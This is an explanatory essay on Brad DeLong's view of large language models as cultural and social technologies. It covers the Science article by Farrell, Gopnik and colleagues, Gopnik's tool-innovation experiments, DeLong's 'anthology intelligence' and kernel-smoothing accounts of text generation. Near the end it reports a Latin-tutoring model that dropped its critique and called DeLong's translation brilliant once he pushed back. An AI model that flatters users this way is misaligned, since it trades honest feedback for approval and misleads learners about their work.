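# Brad DeLong on large language models as cultural and social technologies

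## The view DeLong adopted: AI models as cultural and social technologies

J. Bradford DeLong is an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), a history of the world economy from 1870 to 2010. Since 2023 he has written often about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly in his newsletter *Grasping Reality*. An LLM is a statistical model fitted to an enormous body of human writing, and it produces likely continuations of whatever a user types.

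DeLong regards a large language model as a way to reach what other people have thought and written down, rather than as a mind. He took this view from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. He added mainly history. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, he describes humanity as an "anthology intelligence", a collective capacity to think that has grown with language, writing and institutions. He still agreed with them in April 2026, when he reposted the slides of Shalizi's talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) with warm praise and a list of eight points he would have added or stressed more.

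### The argument of the *Science* article

The four scholars set out their view together in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in the journal *Science* in March 2025 (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They object to a debate that centers on whether large models, which include systems for images and video as well as text, are or will soon become intelligent agents. They propose classifying these models as cultural and social technologies instead.

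Their argument starts from the idea that people learn from the experience of others, including others they never meet. A series of inventions, from speech and pictures to writing, print, film and video, has let people learn from more of these others. As recorded information grew, people built libraries, newspapers and search engines to navigate it. All of these are cultural technologies, which change how people pass information to one another.

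People also depend on institutions that coordinate strangers. Markets, bureaucracies and elections do this by reducing many individual circumstances to something simple enough to act on, such as a price, an official category or a vote count. The authors call these institutions social technologies. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek on prices and the anthropologist James Scott on official categories. They describe the summaries as "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and that the original details can't be recovered from them.

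An earlier essay by Farrell and Shalizi, which DeLong quoted in 2023, illustrates the term with a maker of car batteries. The maker knows nothing about processing lithium and needs to know only what it costs and what it can do in a battery. If the price rises by half, the maker sensibly responds to the scarcity by using less lithium or looking for a different battery chemistry. But the maker never learns whether a mine flooded, a port closed or a competitor opened a factory. All three events can produce the same price, so the price is uninvertible, meaning that nobody can work back from it to the event. The price is also selective, since it can leave out any damage from the mining that nobody has to pay for. The price would be useless to the battery maker without this loss of detail, but the loss can also do harm. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that steered by a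 few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crash of 2008.

On this account, large models give people access to what others have written, as a library does. Like a market or a statistics office, they also rework the material into new forms on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whom AI companies pay to rate a model's answers. The models preserve common patterns in the training text but blur rare ones, so they tend to be least accurate where their data were thin.

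The comparison with prices is inexact in some respects. A model stores some passages word for word, as Shalizi notes in his slides, while a price contains no text. A price also changes as soon as buyers change their minds, whereas companies retrain the largest models only at long intervals. Farrell and Shalizi discuss this difference in feedback in *AI as social technology* (2026).

Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are not agents. They define an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. Large models, they argue, have no conception of truth and falsity and merely generate text and images, and more data and computing power will not change this. They attribute the appearance of personality to an old habit. People find large systems hard to think about, so they think about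 characters instead, such as Hercules, Peter Rabbit and now chatbots.

The article makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that people should not view large models "primarily" as agents, which is a judgement about which description is more useful. The stronger claim is that the models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents", which is a claim about what they are and, together with the remark about scaling, a forecast. The comparison to libraries and markets supports only the weaker claim, because an agent can also transmit culture, as scribes, teachers and translators do.

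The authors leave open the possibility of artificial agents. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not acquire people's truth-finding abilities, given that human brains have them, and they mention robotics as a field where engineers are trying to achieve this. They judged that, as of March 2025, all such systems were far from human capacities.

### Transmission and truth

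The article is a policy essay and reports no experiments. Evidence on the bold claim comes from Gopnik's own laboratory, in Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. The three psychologists distinguish between faithfully passing on a belief or skill, whether or not it fits the facts, and finding out what the facts are by perceiving, experimenting and reasoning about causes. Children do both, and the two can conflict. A child who watches an adult perform a task will often copy every step, including steps that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. This keeps a tradition intact, but a child who only did this would never improve on it.

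They argue that LLMs are excellent at cultural transmission, but that nothing in the models' training aims at truth. They think "hallucination" is a poor word for a model's false statements because it implies that the model can tell true statements from false ones. In statistical terms, imitation is a kind of interpolation, which extends known skills to cases that lie among familiar ones, while innovation requires going beyond those cases.

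They tested the difference with a problem about tools. Each scenario set a goal, such as drawing a circle, but withheld the usual tool (a compass). Participants chose among three objects. One was associated with the missing tool but wouldn't help (a ruler), one looked quite unlike it but would work (a teapot with a round bottom), and one was irrelevant (a stove). In a separate imitation task, participants said which of the same objects went best with the usual tool, and the expected answer was the ruler. The human participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. The researchers put each scenario to five language models six times, once for every order of the options, because the order sometimes changed the answer.

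| Participant | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the workable object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

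As Yiu and colleagues predicted, every model did better at association than at improvising a tool, while adults did the reverse. But GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points at improvising, and that gap could be due to chance, since combining the two published standard errors gives it a standard error of about 5.3 points. The gap between GPT-4 and the adults is far too large to be explained this way. OpenAI's scores for improvising rose from 8.9% with its oldest model to 75.9% with its newest, which does not look like a fixed limit. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 owed its lead over the other models to the images in its training or to human ratings of its answers.

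Their other line of work used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up when the right block, or sometimes the right combination of blocks, is on it. The team invented the machine, and the word "blicket" for the blocks that work it, so that nobody could have learned the answer from someone else. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets. Several LLMs, given the children's own observations in words, failed to infer the principle. The models were at a disadvantage because they could not try the blocks themselves, but some may also have had an advantage, since they cited the team's published papers as the source of their answers. Two reinforcement-learning programs, which do learn by acting, also remained far behind the children, so failure on the task is not limited to systems that learn from text.

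These results describe models from 2022 and 2023 that their makers have long since replaced, and the paper's full title includes a "(Yet)" in its claim that LLMs cannot do what children can. The distinction between transmission and truth is still useful, because we can ask of any later system which of its abilities could have come from the records people left behind and which need contact with the world.

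### Where the category ends

The *Science* article gives many examples of a cultural technology but no sharp definition. Shalizi (2025) supplied one a month later in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He writes that all technologies are cultural in a weak sense, because people hand them down, but a specifically cultural technology changes how people hand things down, as writing, printing and sound recording did. He counts LLMs as cultural technologies because they are a new form of information retrieval. Paper card catalogues also put inquirers in touch with other minds, and he thinks fearing that LLMs will turn into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about the catalogues running wild.

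The comparison with institutions goes back to the early days of AI research. Shalizi retells a story from the memoirs of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and a founder of the field. In January 1956, Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They wrote the program's parts on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one routine or held one piece of memory when called on, and together they proved the theorems. Simon later treated markets and bureaucracies as information-processing systems in the same sense.

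Shalizi uses a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun to describe what such systems give their users. Intelligence is an individual's live problem-solving, which ends when that person dies, while intellect is thought that people have stored in shared forms. Barzun's example of intellect is the alphabet, which millions of people learn who could never have invented it. Shalizi argues that LLMs provide intellect on demand. They have absorbed the formulas and conventions of many traditions, from the layout of a scientific paper to the plot of a folk tale, and make these available to people who never trained in those traditions.

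Farrell and colleagues say that steam and electricity can have cultural effects without being cultural or social technologies themselves, and they give no rule for telling the two kinds of technology apart. Yet they list rapid mail among the cultural technologies on which early modern science depended. If a fast mail coach counts as a cultural technology, a steam train full of newspapers would seem to count too.

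Shalizi's definition partly answers this. A steam engine is not a cultural technology, because it turns heat into motion whether it drives a cotton mill or pulls a mail train. The postal service is one because it exists to carry messages, however they are transported. The telegraph is also a cultural technology, but the electricity it runs on is not. By this definition, LLMs are cultural technologies whenever people use them to find, condense or restate what others have written. The definition fits other kinds of AI less well. A program that predicts how proteins fold is hard to describe as a means of passing on culture, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that their focus on LLMs plays down such uses.

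The social half of the category is less clearly bounded than the cultural half. Farrell and Shalizi define a social technology as "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings", but the steam-powered factory reorganised relations between employers and workers as thoroughly as any bureaucracy. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, calls great technological and great social changes inseparable. A defender could reply that the factory, as an arrangement of people, did the reorganising and steam only drove the machines, but an LLM also reorganises nothing until an employer or a school puts it to use. LLMs do differ from steam engines in that they consist of patterns in other people's words, so using one puts the user in a relation with those people. This difference justifies comparing LLMs with print and markets, but not dividing all technology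 cleanly into two kinds. Farrell seems to have seen some of this difficulty. Five months after the article, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, which Digital Humanities Now excerpted, he conceded that a perspective that simply put changes in culture and society at the centre was "still too broad".

Farrell and colleagues write that thinking of the models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Readers with larger hopes or fears for AI may still hear the comparison with libraries as playing down its importance. The historical argument shows only that the models could have a large impact, since its examples are the most consequential cultural and social technologies, and Farrell and colleagues themselves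 name Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited.

The literary scholar Ted Underwood develops the hopeful case in *A more interesting upside of AI*, a blog post from mid-2025. He admits that "this is more like writing" tends to depress AI enthusiasts, but he thinks they underrate writing. Writing let people step back from language, compare texts and build things that speech could not support, such as the index and the scientific paper. Generative models might let people do the same with styles and habits of thought. His example is a feature of the image generator Midjourney that turns a user's choices between pairs of pictures into a code. The user can then apply the code to any image, strongly or faintly, like a newly invented adjective. Underwood offers this as a sketch of what might be possible, and he grants that a power to edit culture could have very dark uses.

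Underwood's definition is also wider than Shalizi's. He says cultural technologies work by "transmitting and enacting patterns of behavior". "Enacting" suits LLMs better than the card catalogue, because a chatbot writes an applicant's letter, while a catalogue can lead the applicant to a book of model letters. The word also brings cultural technologies closer to agents, which the *Science* article distinguished from them.

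## DeLong's 2023 reply: institutions and humanity's collective intelligence

DeLong worked out his own version of this view in June 2023, almost two years before the *Science* article, when he replied to Farrell and Shalizi's essay in *The Economist*. His reply already centred on the idea of an anthology intelligence.

### Markets and states as older monsters

*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) began with an internet joke in which people in the technology industry draw language models as shoggoths wearing a smiling mask. Shoggoths are monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, artificial servants that rebelled against their creators. Many who shared the picture fear a "Singularity", in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would displace or destroy humanity. AGI is a hypothetical system with the full range of human abilities.

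Farrell and Shalizi like the picture but think its users have the history wrong. They argue that the true Singularity began at least two centuries ago, with the industrial revolution, and that people have lived among shoggoths ever since. These shoggoths are the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy, which the *Science* article later called social technologies, and they are indifferent to the individuals they harm. LLMs are the newest shoggoths. They look more human than a market does, but Farrell and Shalizi consider them no more and no less beyond human control than the older ones.

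They therefore ask how LLMs, the newest monster, will combine with the older ones. Officials might use LLMs to apply complex regulations to novel cases, although LLMs leave no paper trail. Pollsters might question a model instead of the public. The essay argues that people have kept some freedom by setting the monsters against one another, using bureaucracy to limit markets and democracy to hold bureaucrats to account.

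*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell 2023), a longer version, explains why Farrell and Shalizi date the monsters so late. Before modern times, most people traded, paid dues and settled disputes through people they knew personally. This suited human brains, but it was a poor way to organise people who lived even twenty miles apart. Markets and states could coordinate strangers, but in doing so became incomprehensible to the people inside them.

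The linguistics blog Language Log, in *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, called the comparison brilliant but asked why it should stop at two centuries, and one reader proposed religions as older shoggoths. Another reader objected that a market or a bureaucracy would vanish if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would not. Shalizi himself supplies a premise for this objection in *On Shoggothim* (2023), on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, where he writes that the older systems "actually run on human beings". People can stop such a system by refusing to work for it, but a running program does not depend on them in the same way. The history shows that people can live with vast, indifferent systems, but all its examples need people to keep running.

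### DeLong's longer history

DeLong replied within about a day. He asked how people come to live under powers they can't control, even though those powers consist of their own actions and ideas. He began his answer with Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in what is now northern Israel, as it was 750,000 years ago.

He took the example from *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) by Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard. The inhabitants were *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species with a smaller brain. They kept hearths and made tools from giant slabs of stone that they brought from a distant quarry. They caught at least nine types of fish and gathered a prickly water lily that grows underwater. Henrich argues that nobody could have worked all this out in a lifetime, so people must have been learning from one another and accumulating know-how.

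DeLong infers that the group was already a limited anthology intelligence. Members of a band of about fifty could learn whatever any one of them knew, and they could also learn from ancestors and neighbouring bands. He adds that individuals were "pretty dumb" and still are, since they can barely remember in the morning where they left their keys.

Language then greatly increased what a group could think. DeLong lists communication technologies more or less in order: language, writing, printing, mass media, social media and algorithmic feeds. He gives a separate list of technologies for organising society: dominance, prestige, reciprocal gift-exchange, redistribution, propaganda, charisma, honour, the market economy, bureaucracy and algorithmic classification. The two lists roughly correspond to the later pairing of "cultural" and "social" technologies. But DeLong covers a wider range than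 Farrell and Shalizi, because he includes dominance and gift-exchange, which work among people who know each other.

Algorithms come last on both lists, and DeLong calls machine learning their fullest form so far. He was thinking more of systems that decide what each person sees and hears, or what resources each person gets, than of chatbots. News feeds and credit scores are examples.

The latest stage coexists with earlier ones. DeLong also divides history into eleven "modes", from hunter-gatherers to an "Info-Biotech" mode that he dates to 2025. He describes the United States as a mixture of Info-Biotech, the global value chains of the 1990s and the mass production of the 1950s. He estimates that the lives of close to a billion people still rest on a mixture of modes that reaches back to the "Imperial-Commercial" mode of about 1600.

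### What an anthology intelligence is

Two years later, in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, an outline for a possible lecture, DeLong defined an anthology intelligence as collective, cumulative and self-reinforcing. He connected it with "time-binding", Alfred Korzybski's term for accumulating knowledge across generations, and with large-scale cooperation among people who are not kin.

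Most of this comes from Henrich, whose term is the "collective brain". Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that a population invents faster when it is larger, better connected and more varied in its ways of thinking. Their evidence includes a study by Winkler and colleagues of US patents from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more innovations per person, and the effect was greater where the population was more diverse, as measured by surnames. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties, which suggests that the surroundings mattered as well as the person.

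Henrich and Muthukrishna add that too much connection can slow invention, because everyone adopts an early success instead of developing alternatives. DeLong's list of communication technologies leaves out this condition. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished after Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. LLMs could have a similar effect if millions of people took their first ideas from the same few models.

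In *Do Birds Do It Much Better?*, DeLong says he is "much more than half-convinced" by Henrich that individual humans have only a slight edge over chimpanzees. He notes that crows seem to match chimpanzees with a quarter as many neurons in the relevant part of the brain, so neuron counts alone explain little. He still puts humanity's total at 700 quadrillion cortical neurons, but multiplying his own figures of 8.4 billion people and 16 billion neurons per person gives about 134 quintillion, almost 200 times as many. Neither total measures collective intelligence, since neurons in different heads communicate only through speech, writing and example.

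DeLong (2026), in *Anthology Super-Intelligence*, uses a television survival show to make the same point about individuals. Melissa Miller, a wilderness skills expert from Michigan, spent 21 days in the Ecuadorian Amazon with a partner, a fishing line and a knife. She lost 17 pounds, and her partner, a former US Army Ranger, lost 32. The story illustrates the argument but is a weak test of it, because the pair lacked local knowledge as well as company and equipment. Someone who had grown up in that forest would probably have eaten better, and comparing that person with the pair would support Henrich more directly.

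### From anthology intelligence to "superintelligence"

In the outline posted on 19 June 2025, DeLong goes further, writing that people don't need to build superintelligence "because we did it already" (DeLong 2025). By 2026 he had arranged the idea in stages and named them after the AI industry's abbreviations.

| DeLong's name | When | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited anthology intelligence | About 750,000 years ago | Bands shared skills and divided up tasks, probably without language |
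| Anthology intelligence ("AI") | By 70,000 BCE | People could talk about things that were not present, and gossip spread what each one knew |
| Anthology general intelligence ("AGI") | After people settled to farm, about 7000 BCE | People could own more tools than they could carry, and build reminders into their surroundings |
| Anthology superintelligence ("ASI") | Since about 3000 BCE | Writing and calculation connected people across distance and time |

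The last stage comes from DeLong's introduction to Shalizi's slides. DeLong presented the two stages before it on 28 April 2026 at All Souls College, in the annual *Sir John Hicks Memorial Lecture* (2026) of the Oxford Centre for Economic and Social History. Hicks helped build the standard tools of economics, but according to DeLong's *Theories of Economic History I* (2026), he came to doubt that they could explain growth and turned to a theory of historical stages.

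DeLong (2026), in *Theories of Economic History III*, told the audience to look for an AI among the people in the room, not in the computer at the podium. He admitted that nobody knows when full language appeared. He based his confidence partly on how hard people find it to keep a secret, which suggested to him that sharing information must once have brought a great advantage. He had warned about this kind of reasoning in the 2025 outline, where he worried that the subject tends to degenerate into "just so stories".

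The lecture also contains a calculation that sits awkwardly with the word "superintelligence". DeLong estimates the growth of technology, meaning humanity's collective ability to manipulate nature and organise itself, by adding the growth rate of income per person to half the growth rate of population. He includes population because a larger number of people must share the same resources, so holding income steady takes better technology. The weight of one half is a compromise, and he invites anyone with a better idea to offer it. He guesses that from 70,000 to 3000 BCE the population rose from 5,000 to 45 million while yearly income per person fell from $1,600 to $1,200:

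[ln(45/0.005)/2 + ln(1200/1600)] / 67,000 ≈ 0.00006

This is about 0.6% per century. DeLong thinks most modern ancestry comes from the 5,000, who were a small core group. If we start instead from 400,000, his figure for all the communities that contributed to modern genes, the rate falls to about 0.3%. DeLong remarks that an AGI is supposed to improve itself, and that humanity was not very good at improving itself.

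For most of its existence, the collective intelligence DeLong describes produced very little growth. It also differs from what people in the AI debate usually mean by superintelligence, which is a system that outperforms humans and might pursue its own goals. Humanity has no single set of goals. A machine might still add to the collective superintelligence that already exists. On their podcast, *"Hexapodia" Is the Key Insight*, Smith and DeLong argue that any true AI would be much smarter once connected to the human network, which is a reason to expect the two to work together.

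DeLong does not assume that humanity's collective intelligence is wise. He writes that it has "a profoundly disordered soul" (DeLong 2024, *What the East African Plains Ape Anthology Intelligence Has Managed to Do*). The 2025 outline ends with the question of whether being supersmart makes humanity "superwise" or only "more powerfully superstupid". He did not answer this question in his Oxford lecture. According to the lecture's web page (DeLong 2026, *Zoom Video (& Slides) & Links to Edited Text*), he had promised to finish with lessons for the species, then said that he had lied and left the job to younger historians.

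### A third of the story

DeLong's "one (and only one)" substantial criticism of Farrell and Shalizi in 2023 was that they were too pessimistic. They mostly feared the systems people have built, seeing them as constraints on freedom and as impersonal forces that crush people. DeLong called that a third of the story. The other two-thirds, he argued, were that these systems make people collectively productive and intelligent, and so empower them as individuals too.

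Farrell replied in the comments that he and Shalizi were not "blithely optimistic", but agreed that people can't do without these vast systems, even while resisting their encroachments. He said they wanted to move the debate away from a fight between those who dread AGI and those who celebrate software, and towards the specific consequences of a new form of representation. He expected some people to be far more optimistic than they were and others to find them not nearly pessimistic enough. On his blog, Shalizi called DeLong's commentary thoughtful and agreed with Farrell's response.

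Farrell and DeLong disagree little about the facts. Farrell's longer version credits markets, bureaucracy and democracy with enormous benefits. Shalizi describes it as the older text that he and Farrell cut down for *The Economist*, so the cuts may account for some of the gloom. Farrell and DeLong do differ on the balance of benefit and harm, though neither measures it. Farrell suspects that the systems are more apt to amplify the worst in people than the best, while DeLong gives twice as much weight to empowerment as to harm.

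DeLong also sees more continuity with the past than Farrell and Shalizi do. He thinks markets and algorithms continue something that made humans successful from the start, while they think modern institutions broke with a world in which people dealt mainly with those they knew. If he is right, there is more reason to expect that LLMs will empower people as earlier technologies did. But his own lecture weakens the claim that collective gains also empower individuals. He estimates that farming supported a vastly larger population with many more tools, but left the average person shorter, less well nourished and a quarter poorer.

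### Slow AI

DeLong returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, which expands a short note he had attached to a Farrell cross-post. He calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow AI", information-processing systems in which people do the processing. He adds three more kinds. Ideologies give people shared assumptions, so they can act together without communicating directly. Corporations, including non-profit ones, direct effort through managers, incentives and mission statements. Professions control their members' conduct through codes and credentials, such as the bar exam for lawyers.

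DeLong's example of what such systems can do together is the Manhattan Project, whose success he attributes less to individual genius than to a well-organised network of laboratories, procurement offices and military commands. He gives nearly as much attention to the harms they can do, from the bureaucracy of the Holocaust to the use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. His tone here is closer to Farrell and Shalizi's than it was in his 2023 reply.

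We learn less about LLMs from placing them in the larger family because it includes more kinds of institution. "Slow" also describes a profession better than a stock market, where prices can change within seconds.

DeLong then concedes a difference, guessing that the shoggoths are no longer slow but "fast, adaptive, and—potentially—autonomous". He doesn't develop the point, but it affects the whole comparison. Farrell and Shalizi rely on institutions to check one another, and elections, courts and regulators all take time. A system that acts autonomously would also be hard to reconcile with the *Science* article's claim that large models are fundamentally different from agents.

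James Evans, a co-author of that article, has since moved in this direction. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), he and his co-authors argue that an intelligence explosion is already under way in teams of people and machines and in AI agents that copy themselves and collaborate. On this view, AI systems take part in the collective thinking. In April 2026, DeLong still described them as front ends to what humans had written.

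### Farrell and Shalizi adopt the term

Farrell and Shalizi took up DeLong's phrase in *AI as social technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 11 May 2026. Citing the Oxford lecture, they write that markets, bureaucracy and democracy let human beings become an "anthology intelligence", able to coordinate their use of accumulated knowledge for large-scale ends. They call this the positive aspect of social technologies, and say the negative aspect is that the same systems often look monstrous to people disadvantaged by the power relations they create.

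This gives DeLong much of the balance he had asked for in 2023, but the borrowed term "anthology intelligence" now has a slightly different meaning. DeLong thinks gossip was enough to make even a small band an anthology intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi also mention gossip as a way of keeping track of other people, but they consider such methods hopelessly inadequate for modern societies and credit large institutions with creating anthology intelligence.

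Their historical cases show how such institutions can fail. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the size of harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let buyers across the country trade grain without inspecting it. But the grades were crude, so the owners of grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could mix poor grain with just enough good grain to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people today to have the same trouble describing what AI is doing to them.

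## DeLong's account of what a language model does

DeLong calls language models front ends to human writing because of how he thinks they produce text. He explained this at length in a June 2025 post, *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, whose title also expresses his forecast of the models' economic importance.

### Averaging over similar passages

DeLong compares a language model to the "function machines" of his third-grade maths lessons, which turn an input into an output. The model's input is a sequence of words, and its output is a guess at the next word. The training data contain a vast number of sequences, each followed by the word its writer chose. The machine could look up the next word if the prompt appeared in those data, but almost no prompt does. DeLong estimates that English allows more than a thousand billion billion coherent fifteen-word sentences, and the number of possible longer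 prompts is far larger.

The model therefore relies on passages that are "close" to the prompt and takes a kind of average of the words that followed them. This gives each possible next word a probability. The program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Shalizi, whose notes on the subject DeLong quotes, calls this kernel smoothing. In the standard formula, the probability of word w after prompt c is

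p(w|c) = Σ K(c,cᵢ)·1[wᵢ=w] / Σ K(c,cᵢ)

Both sums run over the passages cᵢ in the training data. The kernel, K(c,cᵢ), measures how similar a passage is to the prompt. The term 1[wᵢ=w] equals 1 if the passage continued with w and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three passages resemble the prompt "The cat lay down on the", with invented similarity scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and they continue with "mat", "rug" and "bench". The scores add up to 1.6, so "mat" gets 0.8/1.6, or 50%, "rug" gets 31% and "bench" gets 19%. Using less similar passages adds some bias, because their next words may not suit the prompt, but it makes the estimate depend less on a few chance examples.

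DeLong adds that a model averages over a lossy compression of its training text, because it is much too small to store the text itself. He also applies the idea beyond chatbots. His abbreviation MAMLM, for "modern advanced machine-learning model", covers any system that classifies or predicts by fitting a very flexible function to a lot of data, such as the systems that target advertisements on Facebook.

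### Steering the average

DeLong thinks that a language model, as an average of the internet, often sounds like a typical internet poster. But on some subjects the typical poster is well informed. DeLong's main example is programming, since very few people post faulty programs as a joke. Users and companies can also steer a model towards better passages.

Prompt engineering changes c in the formula by adding words that bring the prompt closer to passages by knowledgeable people. Retrieval-augmented generation does much of this automatically by first searching a chosen set of documents for relevant text. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people rate a model's answers. DeLong describes this as changing K so that passages with wrong or confusing continuations count as far from the prompt. If the ratings cut the similarity of the "bench" passage to zero, the probability of "mat"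 would rise to 62% and that of "rug" to 38%.

DeLong has built a retrieval system, SubTuringBradBot, to answer students' questions about his views. In *Well! I Am Finally Optimistic About the SubTuringBradBot Project!* (May 2026), he says he wants a conversational way into a database of questions and answers drawn from his work, not a simulation of an internet poster. When asked about the Marshall Plan, the bot named four sources in the database and identified one inference as its own addition. Such a list is also generated text, so it needs to be checked against the database.

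In the same post, DeLong gives an example of how little a front end may contribute to an answer. He asked a Google model running on his own computer what was on his grocery list. The model used all ten of the computer's fast processor cores for three minutes to determine that it should send him an existing file. He estimates that this took 50,000 times as much energy as his brain would use to look at the refrigerator door.

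"Subturingbradbot" is also a tag on several posts, including *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* and the April 2026 repost of Shalizi's slides. The tag does not show that a bot drafted them, because DeLong also uses the name for a section of his newsletter. Substack, which hosts the newsletter, introduced a detector for AI-generated text in July 2026, and DeLong discussed it when reposting Lorenz (2026), *Model Behavior*. A reader asked whether his own posts scored zero for AI assistance. A reply, apparently from DeLong, said that new ones did so far, but that he had not checked the older ones.

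### What the picture leaves out

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. The network then uses these weights to calculate the probabilities, rather than comparing the prompt with a list of stored passages. Its "attention" operation does take weighted averages, but over the words of the current text and in many successive layers. Shalizi acknowledges the difference by calling the smoothing "complicated" and "implicit".

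The formula also doesn't specify what makes two passages similar. If K only counted shared words, the predictions would be poor. If K treats two passages as close because the same chemical reaction or legal principle applies to both, it already contains much of what people call understanding. With the right K, the formula can reproduce any set of probabilities over words that occur in the data, so it sets almost no limit on what a model can do. DeLong's low estimate of the models depends on the further assumption that the similarities they learn are fairly shallow.

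DeLong says that models have evolved to seem plausible to human readers, not to be accurate. This describes training on human ratings well, but since about 2024 companies have also trained models by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests.

### Shalizi's talk and DeLong's additions

Shalizi gave his talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, at a workshop on cultural AI on 10 March 2026. He calls generative AI information retrieval partly because researchers with enough access can estimate how much each training document influenced a given answer. But models also produce text they could not have memorised, which Shalizi attributes to the formulas they have learned. Human culture also relies largely on formulas, which people hand down as traditions that spare them from having to think everything out. He concludes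 that generative AI is mechanised tradition.

Barzun's distinction between intellect and intelligence limits this conclusion. Barzun thought that intellect, meaning stored and shared thought, could amplify intelligence as well as make up for a lack of it. Shalizi therefore offers "an all-access pass to the House of Intellect" as a better description than the AI industry's "geniuses in a data-center". But he adds that the pass covers only the part of the house that is online, and perhaps only the outward forms of traditions without their meaning. He calls the result "incredible, and perhaps a disaster".

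He also argues mathematically that a transformer can't learn some patterns exactly, such as clauses nested to any depth, because it can take in only a limited stretch of text at once. It learns approximations instead, which often work badly on unfamiliar cases. He is right that exact learning is limited, but this restricts models little in practice, because every real computer has finite memory and a model that can save notes is not confined to one stretch of text. The unreliable approximations are a more serious limitation.

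Several of the eight points DeLong added in April describe models as front ends to five millennia of writing. He thinks a model can lead users to the most valuable part of this archive if they supply the right clues, and that it lets them mix several traditions. He also thinks human culture must be very repetitive if smoothing over old text can produce so much apparent understanding.

DeLong's most original points are about choosing which thinker to follow. He thinks this is often the hardest part of standing on the shoulders of giants. He believes models have an advantage here, and compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. A model similarly uses cues, millions of times a second, to select which human conversation to imitate. DeLong describes its apparent reasoning as a series of switches from one conversation to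 another. The comparison also suggests a weakness. Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer, and a model that relies on cues may likewise follow the thinker the user already favours.

In his remaining points, DeLong warns against treating stored thought as a mind. He says that models automate access to the patterns of past thought but have none of the experience or purposes that produced them. In his account, people who mistake a model for an autonomous intelligence forget the authors it draws on, and so overlook who owns and profits from their work. But he also says that much "original" human thinking is the same kind of mimicry. In *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?* (October 2025), he repeats an earlier remark that he can hardly imagine human or canine brains doing anything other than comparing a situation with its near neighbours. If brains work this way too,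 then working this way doesn't show that chatbots are not minds.

### DeLong's doubts

In 2025 DeLong admitted that his account had a problem. Models were doing things that he felt intuitively they "should not be able to do half as well". They still made mistakes that fit his account, and could not reliably turn an article's citations into a complete reference list. In February 2026, in *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*, he reported nine consecutive failures to list the knights at Ashford Meadow, a tournament in George R. R. Martin's fiction. A system built for plausibility could easily make this mistake, since a wrong knight from the same fictional world sounds as plausible as a right one.

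A Latin lesson inclined him toward the opposite view. In June 2026, in *Stochastic Parrots on the Palatine Hill*, he described a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that sent him a sentence of Cicero to translate every day. The model first treated one of his translations as clumsy English and suggested smoother versions. When he asked whether the heavy rhythm was faithful to Cicero, it immediately agreed and called his version brilliant. DeLong found the praise obsequious, but he had happily spent ten minutes on Latin grammar. He guessed that the lesson worked because teachers have discussed single sentences this way for centuries, and their discussions are in the training data.

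A reader replied that the model had only polished DeLong's English. It never went back to the Latin or pointed out that *istam* makes the conspiracy "that conspiracy of yours", or that *in qua* refers to the city of Rome. This is a strong objection. DeLong's ten minutes show that the model motivated him, but they are weak evidence that it taught him Latin well.

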